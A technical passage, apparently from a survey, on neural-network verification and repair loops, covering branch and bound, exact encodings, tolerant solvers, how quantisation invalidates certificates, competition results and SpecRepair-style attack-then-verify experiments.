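Cutting the range of r at 0.699, 0.7 and 0.701 produces four pieces on which no neuron switches between on and off. The network is a straight line on each piece, so linear bounds are exact. The minima are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, all above zero, so the verifier returns "verified". If time runs out before it finishes, it returns "unknown".

A verifier can also prove the specification without such well-placed cuts. If it halves every undecided piece and uses the best α each time, it finishes after nine splits, with ten pieces. Interval arithmetic needs far more. Even on the last of the four pieces, from 0.701 to 1, where r is constant at 0.5, it gives a lower bound of -238.7, because it treats the three large terms as independent when they share an input and cancel. It proves the specification there only once this piece is cut into about 480 parts, each at most 0.000625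 wide.

Halving input ranges works well when there are few inputs, but an image has thousands. The alternative is to split on a neuron, treating z ≥ 0 (on) and z ≤ 0 (off) as separate cases. According to *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024), α,β-CROWN usually splits neurons, but users configure it to split inputs for control systems with few state variables. The β in its name refers to the multipliers that incorporate the neuron splits into the linear bounds.

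Splitting on neurons makes the method complete for ReLU networks. There are finitely many cases, and once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and a linear program decides the case exactly. Three neurons allow eight combinations, of which r can produce four, but the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network allow 2^300, or about 10^90. The method is practical only because good bounds settle most cases long before every neuron is fixed.

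### Exact encodings

Instead of starting from loose bounds and tightening them, a verifier can describe the network exactly and pass the description to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The usual encoding gives each unstable ReLU, with input z between l and u and output y, a switch d:

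```
y >= 0,    y >= z,    y <= u d,    y <= z - l (1 - d),    d = 0 or 1
```

The constraints force y to equal z when d = 1 and to equal 0 when d = 0. The solver then minimises f_sat over all inputs and switches, and the result is the true minimum, not a bound on it.

The encoding is closely related to bound propagation. If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints allow exactly the region between the upper line and the ReLU. For r, this relaxed problem has a minimum of -167.5, the same as the best linear bound. Solvers for mixed-integer programs start from this relaxation and branch on the switches, so they too use branch and bound. Tighter values of l and u improve the relaxation, which is why α,β-CROWN computes them by bound propagation before it passes smaller networks to such a solver.

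Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) expresses the question as a logical formula that is true when x is an allowed input, every neuron computes what it should, and the output violates the requirement. Each ReLU becomes the condition that either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. The solver chooses one of these cases for each neuron and checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. Reluplex does this by extending the simplex algorithm for linear programs to handle ReLUs.

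When some solvers find that a combination of neuron states is impossible, they also record it and skip every later case that contains it. In r, for example, the third neuron is on only if x is at least 0.701, and the first is off only if x is at most 0.699, so the two states never occur together. NeuralSAT, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, combines this technique with bounds on the neurons.

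A third exact approach computes the complete set of possible outputs. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) describes how these methods push a polytope, a region with flat sides, through the network. The output set is a union of polytopes, and the methods use linear programs to check whether it lies inside Y. The number of polytopes can grow with the number of on-off combinations, so this approach has the same worst case as the others.

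Deciding whether a ReLU network violates a specification is NP-complete, so every known complete method can take exponential time. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) accepts this result but finds flaws in the earlier proofs. Those proofs translate a logical formula into a network, so that any input that produces the forbidden output is meant to correspond to true-or-false values that satisfy the formula. But the network's inputs can also be fractions, and some fractional inputs produce the forbidden output without corresponding to any such values.

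The SAT ReLU competition benchmark uses the same kind of translation, with a second output that rules out fractional inputs. It has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools decided all 100 formulas correctly in 2026. The worst case is therefore a poor predictor of how hard any particular network will be to verify, but it explains why nobody can guarantee that a complete verifier will finish in time.

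### What a retraining loop can do with "unknown"

An "unknown" from an incomplete verifier means that the bounds were too loose to decide the query. From a complete verifier, it usually means a timeout, and the network may satisfy or violate its specification. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per query, timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries on six image classifiers trained to have good guaranteed bounds. Those timeouts used about 35 days of computation.

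There are enough of those timeouts that they could change how two networks rank. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the wider of two networks has a lower verified accuracy than the narrower one (60.28% against 66.04%) but more timeouts (14.33% of images against 6.58%). If every image that timed out were robust, the wider network would rank higher.

A loop that receives "unknown" can continue splitting, which is the natural choice when few pieces remain. It can also run the network at the input where the relaxed problem is lowest. For r, this input is x = 0.7, where the relaxed value is -167.5 but the network outputs 0.1, so the candidate is a spurious counterexample caused by the loose bounds. For the unrepaired network, with 600 in place of 400, the relaxed problem is also lowest at x = 0.7, but the network outputs -0.1 there, so the counterexample is real. One bound calculation therefore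 locates a dip that 100 restarts of PGD miss with probability 0.82. The example is favourable because the bottom of the dip lies exactly where a neuron switches on. In a deeper network, the relaxed minimum can be far from any violation.

The loop has to run the network on each candidate before training on it. A spurious candidate already satisfies the constraint it would add, so the training step may leave the weights unchanged, and the verifier will then return the same candidate in the next round.

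Spurious violations can also appear in a verifier's estimate of the possible outputs. In an example by Anderson and colleagues, class B must score strictly higher than class A for all inputs in a square. The verifier encloses the possible outputs in a zonotope, a symmetric region with flat sides. This zonotope contains a point where both classes score 1.2, which would be a violation, but no input in the square produces it. If the verifier uses two smaller zonotopes, one for each state of a neuron, neither contains this point and the proof succeeds.

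The loop can also change the network to tighten the bounds. Linear bounds are differentiable in the weights, so Shi and colleagues add a penalty on the bound to the training loss. But on r, the easiest way to raise the bound is to shrink the factor 400 towards zero, which removes a harmless dip that the network may need for its ordinary task.

### Verifiers that attack first

Charon, the verifier by Anderson and colleagues, repeats its PGD attack on every piece it splits off. If PGD fails, Charon still uses the point x* where PGD ended. The location of x*, the margin there and the size of the gradient help determine whether Charon encloses the outputs in intervals or zonotopes, how many it uses, and where it cuts the piece if the proof fails. The cut can pass through the centre of the piece, x* or any point between them. Anderson and colleagues tuned these rules automatically on 12 ACAS Xu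 properties.

They then compared Charon with two complete verifiers on 585 robustness problems for image classifiers. Charon found violations in 123 of them, Reluplex in one and ReluVal in none. ReluVal has no separate search for counterexamples, so most of this difference probably comes from Charon's use of PGD. But Charon also proved more specifications than ReluVal, which proved only between 35% and 70% of those that Charon did.

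The 2026 competition shows more clearly what each part contributes, because one entrant, SuperSimple, runs PGD and then computes linear bounds, without any splitting. It found 1,007 violations, against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 specifications, against 1,982. Each tool found 662 of its violations in a single benchmark of small text classifiers. Without that benchmark, SuperSimple found 66% as many violations as α,β-CROWN and a quarter as many proofs. In a benchmark whose designers hid counterexamples from gradient attacks, SuperSimple found none and α,β-CROWN found 45. Attacks thus find most of the violations when counterexamples are easy to find, while proofs depend much more on branch and bound.

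### Answers with a tolerance

Charon, as first described, might never stop. If a piece contains a violation that PGD keeps missing, the verifier can neither prove nor refute the piece, so it keeps splitting. Anderson and colleagues solve this by accepting x* as a violation if its margin is at most a small positive number δ, instead of at most zero. The bounds on the output tighten as the pieces shrink. When a piece is small enough, either the lower bound is above zero and the proof succeeds, or every margin in the piece is below δ and Charon can report any point in it as a violation. Charon then always terminates, but a reported violation may have a margin slightly above zero and so not be a real one.

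The idea comes from solvers for formulas with functions such as sine and exponentials, which appear when a specification covers a physical system as well as a network. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, start from the fact that no algorithm can decide all such formulas once sine is allowed. They define an easier problem with two possible answers:

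- "unsat": the formula has no solution
- "δ-sat": a weakened formula has a solution, in which every equation f = 0 becomes |f| ≤ δ

They prove that an algorithm can always give one of these answers correctly if all variables have bounded ranges. The proof uses a grid fine enough that no function in the formula changes by more than δ/4 between neighbouring points, so checking the grid points is enough. When both answers are true, the solver may return either.

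dReal, a solver that *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes, works in this framework and also produces proofs of its answers. As in VNN-LIB, the formula describes a counterexample, so an "unsat" from dReal means "verified", with no tolerance involved. A "δ-sat" means only that a counterexample exists to a slightly loosened problem. The tolerance is one-sided, and it errs in the safe direction.

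How much the weakening loosens the problem depends on how the user writes the formula. For r with δ = 0.001, if the formula contains the output as a single expression, "δ-sat" requires an output below 0.001. The minimum output is 0.1, so dReal has to answer "unsat". If the user instead introduces a variable t for the sum of the three neurons, which r multiplies by -400, the weakened equation lets t be off by 0.001. This can shift the output by 0.4, from 0.1 to -0.3, so the weakened formula has a solution and dReal may answer "δ-sat" even though the network satisfies its specification. A loop that uses dReal should therefore run the network on each reported point, as it would with any other candidate.

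### Any counterexample or the worst one

Verifiers also differ in which counterexample they return. Boetius and colleagues call a verifier "early-exit" if it stops at the first counterexample and "optimal" if it always returns the most-violating one. On the unrepaired running example, an early-exit verifier might return 0.69985, while an optimal one must return 0.7.

Branch and bound can stop at the first counterexample or continue until it finds the worst violation. To find the worst violation, it records the lowest value found so far, discards every piece whose lower bound is at or above that value, and continues until no pieces are left or the remaining gap is negligible. A mixed-integer solver does this by default when its objective is to minimize f_sat. If it is given only the constraint that f_sat be negative, it can stop at the first solution. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions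 Represented by ReLU Networks* shows that each of the main families of verifiers can be extended to find the optimum.

Most available verifiers are early-exit because users usually need to know only whether a violation exists. Boetius and colleagues had to modify an existing verifier, ERAN, to obtain an optimal one. Both kinds must rule out every violation before returning "verified", so that answer means the same from either. In earlier rounds, however, the choice between them can determine whether the retraining loop ends.

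### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, count eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in total. α,β-CROWN came first, deciding 3,164 problems (94%). Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

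ACAS Xu shows how much has changed since Reluplex. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two. The results of α,β-CROWN on other benchmarks are more mixed:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Verified | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
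| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binary networks, traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters does not determine how hard a problem is. VGG-16, the largest network in the table, has no undecided problems, while the vision transformers, about two thousand times smaller, have the most. Some of the VGG-16 specifications let only a single pixel change, which leaves few neurons unstable. Transformers multiply and divide internal values by one another, and linear bounds are looser for these operations than for a ReLU.

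The choice of problems also affects the counts. For CIFAR-100, the designers removed every image that plain linear bounds could verify, so the 80% that α,β-CROWN decided is a share of the harder images only. For the vision transformers, they removed both the easily verified images and those on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. One tool, ACT, answered "verified" on all 200 remaining problems, far more than any other tool. With so few known counterexamples left, the competition had almost no way to check whether all those answers were right.

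## What may be claimed about the final network, and why the last check must be sound

The claims a user may make about a network after a retraining loop depend on how the loop's last search for counterexamples ended. The table gives the strongest claim that each result supports by itself.

| Last result | Exact claim about the current weights | Inputs covered | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
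| Attack finds nothing | This attack, with these settings and starting points, met no violation | The inputs it tested | Every other allowed input |
| N fresh random samples find nothing | With confidence 1 - δ, the violating fraction is at most ln(1/δ)/N | Most inputs, as weighted by the sampling distribution | Which inputs fail and how badly; other distributions |
| Incomplete verifier returns "verified" | No allowed input violates the specification | All allowed inputs | Inputs outside the specification; rounding; bugs in the verifier |
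| Complete verifier returns "verified" | No allowed input violates the specification | All allowed inputs | Inputs outside the specification; rounding; bugs in the verifier |
| "Unknown" or timeout | None | None | Whether the network satisfies the specification |

The two "verified" rows are identical because both kinds of verifier are sound. Completeness matters while the loop is still running. Interval arithmetic returned "unknown" for the repaired example r, even though r satisfies its specification. A loop that treats "unknown" as failure would keep retraining a network that needs no repair.

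After the verifier times out, a user can still report the results of an attack or random sampling on the same weights. If the verifier splits the input set, the pieces it proved before the timeout remain proved. The user can limit the claim to those pieces, or shrink the claimed region until the verifier proves the specification there.

A repair tool can label its output as proven or unproven. *ADVREPAIR* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) trains a small "patch" network for each image neighbourhood that needs repair and adds the patch's outputs to those of the original classifier. The training loss comes from DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds. When the loss for a neighbourhood reaches zero, the bounds prove that no attack succeeds there. If every patch reaches zero loss within a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm returns a repair "with provable guarantee". Otherwise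 it returns the network labelled as a repair without one.

### The argument for a final verification

The case for a sound check after the last change to the weights has four premises:

- A certificate concerns one network with one set of weights.
- Retraining changes the weights.
- Retraining enforces the requirement only at the counterexamples found so far, and there are finitely many of them.
- An attack or a random sample that finds nothing has tested only finitely many further inputs.

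Retraining changes the weights, so any earlier certificate applies to a different network. Neither retraining nor an attack that finds no counterexample can replace a new certificate, because both try only finitely many inputs, and an allowed set such as a box contains infinitely many. A claim about every input in the set is justified only if a sound verifier returns "verified" for the new weights.

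On the running example f, suppose the search returns x = 0.7001, where h is 0.0009 and f is -0.04. If retraining changes only the factor 600 and stops as soon as this point passes, the factor falls to 0.5/0.0009, or about 555.6. The network then outputs 0 at 0.7001 but about -0.056 at 0.7, so more than half of the worst violation remains.

The remaining violation is also harder to find, so a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence after this repair than before it. The violating interval has shrunk from about 0.00033 to 0.0002, which raises the probability that 4,600 random samples all miss it from 0.22 to 0.40. With a step size of 0.0003, a PGD run on the slopes of the dip ends up alternating between two points. Before the repair, at least one of them always violated the requirement. Now both fall just outside the violating interval in about a third of these runs, and the probability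 that 100 restarts all fail rises from 0.82 to 0.88.

Linear bounds still lead a verifier directly to the counterexample at x = 0.7, as they did before the repair. The next retraining step lowers the factor to 500, where f(0.7) is exactly 0 and the requirement holds in real arithmetic, though with no margin. But the user learns that it holds everywhere only when the verifier checks the network again.

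### Loops that already end with a proof

One objection is that a separate final verification is redundant if the loop uses a verifier anyway. This is correct. If the loop stops because a sound verifier returned "verified" for the whole specification, that call is the final verification, and repeating it on the same weights adds nothing to the argument. (A second verifier may still be useful as a guard against bugs in the first.)

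The objection fails if the loop checked only part of the specification. A verifier can check the 25 boxes in a robustness specification from Boetius and colleagues one at a time. Suppose it proves boxes 1 to 6 and finds a counterexample in box 7. Retraining on that counterexample changes the weights for all 25 boxes, so the six proofs no longer apply. If the loop moves on to box 8 and never returns to the first six, it may return "verified" for all 25 boxes, but for several different networks. The last round has to check every box with the weights fixed.

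*Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, 2024) describes a training loop built around this last check. Each round trains a network, encodes it together with the negated requirement as a constraint problem, and runs the solver Gurobi on it. If the solver proves that the problem has no solution, the network is certified and the loop ends. Otherwise, the solver returns up to 50 counterexamples. For each one, the method computes the smallest change to the outputs that would meet the requirement, then adds the corrected example and further points sampled around it to the training data. The next round trains on the enlarged data set from new random weights, so no certificate could carry over from an earlier round.

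The test case is a robot that scores eight household actions from 28 inputs describing the room. One requirement is that mopping must score lowest whenever a child is within 0.6 metres. The loop certified all 15 combinations of network size and learning rate, in 16 to 65 rounds, and the loss on test data hardly changed. A second requirement is that mopping near a person must never score higher than mopping near an animal does in any scenario. Because this compares the network's scores in two situations, the solver needs two copies of the network in the same problem. Most runs met this requirement in under a dozen rounds, but one took 136 rounds and more than 14 hours, and its test loss rose from 0.060 to 0.161. That network's certificate is as valid as the others, because it covers only the requirement and not the quality of the scores.

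One run on the second requirement lasted seven rounds. The solver returned the maximum of 50 counterexamples in each of the first three rounds, one in the fourth, 50 in each of the fifth and sixth, and none in the seventh. A weaker search might have missed the single counterexample in the fourth round and ended the loop there.

The solver calls usually took a small part of the running time. In the 14-hour run they took 91 seconds, and training took nearly all the rest. The exception was a run on the largest network, with 100 hidden neurons, where verification took 5,772 of 8,863 seconds. All these networks are tiny, so verification may not be as fast on larger ones.

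### Changes after verification

Engineers often change a network after its last check. They prune it by deleting connections, quantise it by storing its weights with fewer bits, fine-tune it on new data, or export it to other software. If any of these steps alters a weight or an operation, the result is a new network without a certificate.

Routine 8-bit quantisation can make the repaired example r violate its specification. The output weights of r are -400, 800 and -400. A common 8-bit scheme stores each weight as a whole number of steps from -127 to 127, with the step size chosen so that the largest weight fits exactly. Here the step is 800/127, or about 6.3, so 400 equals 63.5 steps. Rounding ties to the even number gives 64 steps, which turns -400 into about -403.15. The three large terms no longer cancel for x above 0.701, and the output falls to -1.39 at x = 1. The quantised network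 violates its specification for every x above about 0.78, which is 22% of the allowed inputs. None of these inputs are near the dip that the loop repaired.

Using more bits does not always help. With 16 bits, r satisfies its specification again, but it also does with 2, because both outer weights then round to zero and the output never falls below 0.5. Real networks can behave the same way. *QVIP* (2022) cites earlier work which found that, for networks quantised after training, neither robustness nor its absence is monotonic in the number of bits. A proof for the 8-bit version therefore does not carry over to a 16-bit version, or vice versa.

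Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, treat real arithmetic, 32-bit arithmetic and k-bit integer arithmetic as different interpretations of the same network. A verification question must specify one of them, and a proof about the real-valued or 32-bit network gives no formal guarantee about the quantised one. They also prove that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard for specifications written in a standard logic of bit operations, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That class of problems is widely believed to be larger than NP, whereas the real-valued problem is only NP-complete. An engineer who postpones verification until after quantisation may therefore face a harder problem, but the result will apply to the network that will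 run.

Reusing an old proof can speed up the new check. A branch-and-bound proof is a tree of splits, and *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee et al., 2023) found that the tree for a slightly changed network is often similar or identical. Its tool, IVAN, drops the splits that helped little and starts the new proof from the pieces that remain. It computes new bounds for every piece with the new weights, so the result is a full proof about the new network. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu. The same technique should suit a retraining loop, provided that each round adjusts the existing weights instead of starting from random ones.

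Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, measured how much of an old proof still holds after a network is quantised or pruned. Their proofs consist of "cores", small sets of neuron states that cannot occur together with a violation. After they quantised the ACAS Xu networks, every core still held in 17.4% of cases. In another 76.8%, between 95% and 100% of the cores held, and in the remainder at least 90% did. Pruning invalidated more cores. When they removed a fifth of the connections from small digit classifiers, more than 80% of the cores held in only about half of the cases, and at most 20% held in 16.7% of cases. Most of an old proof is therefore often reusable, but in more than four out of five of the quantised cases at least one core no longer held.

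*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) also certifies weights in advance, by computing a connected region around the current weights in which every network meets the requirement. Any later update that stays in the region is safe, and the method projects one that leaves it back inside. For r, the three output weights can each safely move by up to 0.55, in any combination. The three hidden outputs add up to at most 0.9, at x = 1, so such a change lowers the output there by less than the margin of 0.5. The 8-bit rounding moved two weights by 3.15, far outside this region.

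A box can be much smaller than the full set of safe weights. For example, shrinking all three output weights of r towards zero together is safe, but it leaves the box almost immediately. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore also use zonotopes, which can extend further in such slanted directions. Their guarantees limit the average error on an earlier task and rely on a finite sample of its data, so they hold with high probability and for most inputs. A safe region for a specification that covers all inputs would need sound bounds over the inputs and the weights together.

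### Whether generalisation could replace proof

Because neural networks generalise from examples, a network that has learned from thousands of counterexamples might be expected to behave well on the rest. Dong and colleagues, who repair small parts of the input set separately, offer some evidence for this. They observe that counterexamples within a part closely resemble each other, and that fixing one often fixes the others. But this doesn't show that fixing one always fixes the others, and their method still needs its verifier.

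A network that generalises is correct on most inputs from some distribution, which is weaker than meeting a specification that covers all of them. Zavatteri and colleagues use learning theory to argue that their loop ends with high probability, since a finite number of samples is enough to learn a function of this kind. But such results usually allow a small error rate, and their loop allows none. The theory also assumes random samples, as scenario optimisation does, and a solver's counterexamples are not random. Their experiments are better evidence that the loop ends, since every combination they report ended with a certificate.

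The data may conflict with the requirement. In the robot data set, a child is within 0.6 metres in about 2% of the examples, and in three quarters of those the human judges did not rate mopping as the least suitable action. A network that generalised perfectly from these judgements would violate the specification.

Testing finitely many inputs can prove a property in two cases. The first is the earlier fixed grid with a sound limit on steepness, which is in effect another kind of verifier. The second is a finite allowed set. If a sensor reports x to one decimal place, the running example has eleven possible inputs, and running the network on all of them settles the question. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes how engineers can make the set finite by rounding the inputs before they reach the network. This method works for any architecture,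 but only when there are few possible inputs. An image with 784 pixels, each of which can take 15 values, allows about 10^922 combinations.

### Requirements built into the network

If a network satisfies its specification whatever its weights are, retraining cannot make it violate that specification. In the running example, adding a ReLU after the output guarantees this. The network then computes max(0, f(x)), which is never negative, even after further training or 8-bit rounding of the earlier weights.

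More general methods add a layer that moves each output into the allowed set. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a trainable layer for any number of affine constraints, which are linear inequalities with a constant term and may depend on the input. *SOC-Net* (2026) handles second-order cone constraints, which limit the length of a vector computed from the output, and contrasts its approach with penalties in the training loss, which can leave violations on unseen inputs. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) allows a union of polyhedra. A second network estimates which polyhedron is nearest, and the layer projects the output onto it. The allowed outputs for ACAS Xu property 2 form such a union, because at least one of four scores must be no lower than the score for "clear of conflict". In principle, such a layer could enforce property 2 inside its input box, although the outputs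 might jump at the edge of the box.

These methods avoid verifying each new set of weights, because one proof about the layer covers all of them. But they work only if every input has at least one allowed output and the designer knows the allowed set in a form the layer can use. Local robustness around unseen images does not meet the second condition, since the correct label is what the network is supposed to work out.

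Some methods also guarantee less than the full requirement. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) enforces nonlinear constraints by repeatedly correcting the output. Under certain regularity conditions, the remaining violation can provably be made as small as the user likes, but it may not reach zero. A user could still meet the original requirement by enforcing a stricter one, with a margin larger than the tolerance.

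The allowed set can itself come from a trained network. In some of Chung and Kousik's controllers, a learned function marks the states from which the system can stay safe. If that function is wrong, the layer enforces a wrong requirement, so Chung and Kousik train and repair the function with a complete verifier. They still perform a final verification, but on the network that defines the allowed set.

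### The limits set by the specification

A certificate covers only what is in its specification. In the experiments of Boetius and colleagues, the certificate for a successful repair covers small changes to 25 particular images. It does not cover a 26th image, even one of the same digit in similar handwriting.

Adding more images to the specification may help little. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) reports that the neighbourhoods of the MNIST training images cover 0% of the test images. A test image usually differs more from the nearest training image than an adversarial example does. A neighbourhood large enough to contain the test image would therefore also contain the adversarial example, and the proof would fail.

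Geng and colleagues propose specifications based on activation patterns. A pattern lists neurons that are on, and others that are off, for most training images of one class. The verifier then tries to prove that the network assigns that class to every input with this pattern. Verified patterns covered up to 84% of the test images. But such a proof doesn't establish that the network's answer matches what the image shows. In one example, the verified pattern for a 1 matches an image labelled 7. The patterns also depend on the weights, so the same pattern may pick out different inputs after retraining. A repair loop would therefore have to derive both the specification and the proof again.

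Ideally, a specification would cover every input that the network could reasonably receive. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) treats this as impractical for most applications because nobody can say exactly which images, for example, count as reasonable handwritten digits. It instead uses neighbourhoods of test images, assuming that inputs close to real data are reasonable too.

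The inputs to ACAS Xu are easy to describe, but the usual properties do not cover the system's purpose, which is to prevent collisions. Each property concerns a single run of a network, whereas a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran analysed the whole sequence by working backwards from collision states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They still found cases in which the original networks steer the aircraft into a collision. Even if a network were repaired to satisfy property 2 and every other single-run property in the benchmark, with a sound certificate for each, such collisions would remain possible.

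## Repair experiments: attack first, verifier when the attack fails

A repair loop can use an attack for most of its searching and still end with a sound check. It retrains on the counterexamples the attack finds and calls the verifier only when the attack finds none. Retraining continues if the verifier finds a counterexample; otherwise, the loop ends when the verifier returns "verified", with the same certificate that a verifier-only loop would give. The attack is therefore worth adding only if it saves time or leads to better repairs.

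### SpecRepair

*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool built this way. Its attack, SpecAttack, minimises the satisfaction function with a global optimiser. The optimiser spreads sample points over the whole input box, uses them to pick out areas that may contain separate low points, and searches locally in each. It keeps searching after the first negative value, because inputs with larger violations led to more successful repairs in the paper's experiments.

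The retraining step minimises the ordinary training loss plus a penalty for each counterexample x_i:

```
μ_i × max(0, -f_sat(net_θ(x_i)))
```

The penalty is zero once the network gives an acceptable output at x_i. Each weight μ_i starts at 1 and doubles whenever x_i is still a counterexample after a round of training. When SpecAttack finds no more counterexamples, the verifier ERAN checks the network, and retraining resumes if ERAN finds one.

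On 36 ACAS Xu repair cases, 33 of which concern property 2, SpecRepair produced 28 verified networks within three hours each. Six cases timed out. In the other two, SpecAttack found no counterexample, but ERAN hit its internal time limit and returned "unknown". A longer limit might have settled these two, but Bauer-Marquart and colleagues kept ERAN's default settings.

They also ran ERAN on networks repaired by DL2, an earlier method that builds the requirement into the training loss. DL2 generates counterexamples during training, but it has no verifier and stops after a large number of iterations. Only 3 of its 36 ACAS Xu networks and 10 of its 100 digit classifiers passed, but all 100 of its classifiers for small colour photographs did. The ACAS Xu failures are partly due to DL2's fixed loss function, so its counterexample search is not the only cause. The failures still show that completing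 DL2's training is little evidence that a network meets the requirement.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues wrote that SpecRepair typically needs its verifier only once, for the final proof. Two of them tested this claim in the 2023 study whose theory is covered in earlier sections.

### Four sources of counterexamples with the same retraining

Boetius and colleagues compared an optimal verifier, an early-exit verifier, PGD and SpecAttack as sources of counterexamples. They used four sets of repair problems:

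- **Handwritten digits:** 50 cases, all starting from the same small convolutional network. Each case uses the 25-image robustness specification described earlier, with images on which the network was not robust.
- **ACAS Xu:** 34 networks that violate property 2.
- **Collision detection:** 100 cases for a network with 20 hidden neurons that predicts whether two moving particles will collide. Each case requires robustness around ten inputs.
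- **Database index:** 50 networks that each predict which of 304 blocks of a sorted list contains a given number. The prediction may be off by at most one block.

All the experiments used SpecRepair's penalty method for retraining. Both verifiers were versions of ERAN. Each source returned one counterexample per call, so none had the advantage of supplying more. PGD made ten random starts and used Adam, a common training optimiser, to choose its steps. When an attack found no counterexample, the early-exit verifier ran next. The time limit was three hours for the digit and ACAS Xu cases and one hour for the rest.

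The table gives the number of successful repairs, with the median accuracy of the repaired networks in brackets.

| Problems | Cases | Optimal verifier | Early-exit verifier | PGD first | SpecAttack first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50 | 48 (97.4%) | 50 (97.5%) | 50 (97.4%) | 50 (97.5%) |
| ACAS Xu | 34 | 28 (99.6%) | 34 (99.6%) | not reported | 34 (99.6%) |
| Collision detection | 100 | 90 (89.8%) | 90 (90.2%) | 89 (90.0%) | 88 (89.9%) |
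| Database index | 50 | 46 (90.9%) | 46 (90.9%) | 47 (90.0%) | 45 (91.0%) |

For ACAS Xu, "accuracy" means agreement with the original network's advisories on a grid of more than 24 million inputs, leaving out the counterexamples.

### The worst counterexample was rarely worth the wait

Repair with the optimal verifier succeeded on 28 of the 34 ACAS Xu networks (Boetius and colleagues give the rate as 82.5%) and timed out on the other six, while repair with the early-exit verifier succeeded on all of them. On both the ACAS Xu and the digit networks, the optimal verifier more often than not needed fewer retraining steps, since removing the worst violation tends to remove milder ones too. But finding the worst violation took so much longer that the early-exit verifier usually finished first. On the two sets of smaller networks, the total times seldom differed by more than 30 seconds.

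The experiments showed no sign of the endless loops that arbitrary counterexamples can cause in theory. Repairs failed because they timed out or because retraining could not remove the counterexamples, and none failed because of an exceedingly long series of steps.

The small differences in the last two rows of the table arose instead because, for some networks, retraining failed on the counterexamples from one source but succeeded on those from another. The choice of source can therefore affect whether retraining works as well as how long the search takes. No source was consistently better at making retraining succeed.

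### PGD on the digit classifier

On the digit classifier, PGD was about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier and could also find larger violations. It therefore sometimes reduced the number of retraining steps, as the optimal verifier does, in a small fraction of that verifier's computing time. Starting with PGD was fastest in 35 of the 50 cases (70%), the early-exit verifier alone in 13 (26%), SpecAttack in one and the optimal verifier in none. In the remaining case, the two best options finished within 30 seconds of each other.

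It may seem odd that adding such a fast attack could slow the loop down in a quarter of the cases. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let one retraining step take t seconds, one attack a seconds and one verifier call v seconds. Suppose a verifier-only loop needs n retraining steps. An attack-first loop needs m steps on the attack's counterexamples and then k more on the verifier's, without going back to the attack. The total times are

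```
verifier only:   n t + (n + 1) v
attack first:    (m + k) t + (m + 1) a + (k + 1) v
```

The extra call in each term is the one that finds no violation. With invented values of t = 20, a = 10, v = 100, n = 5 and m = 6, the verifier-only loop takes 700 seconds. The attack-first loop takes 410 seconds if the verifier finds one further violation, but 770 if it finds four. The saving therefore depends on k, the number of violations that the verifier finds after the attack fails.

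Boetius and colleagues report that k was often well above zero in their experiments. After the attack had stopped finding counterexamples, the verifier often found more, and the loop needed several further retraining steps. They give no exact counts, but this result contradicts the earlier expectation that one verifier call would usually be enough. Without the verifier, the loop would often have stopped with a network that still violated its specification.

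The calculation treats all verifier calls as equally long, which overstates the attack's benefit. An attack replaces only the calls that find a violation, which can end early, and the verifier must still complete the final proof. The attack may also make that proof harder. On ACAS Xu, SpecAttack took about a tenth of the early-exit verifier's time per search, but the final verifier calls sometimes took longer than in the verifier-only loop, and some repairs needed more steps. The overall advantage was smaller than the attack's speed would suggest. Boetius and colleagues conclude that an attack's value for repair depends on more than its speed, but they leave open what else matters.

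The 70% figure is not a reliable guide to other problems, because all 50 cases start from one small network and the comparison depends on how fast ERAN was. An attack can save little time when the verifier is as fast as α,β-CROWN now is on ACAS Xu.

### Blind spots that depend on the network

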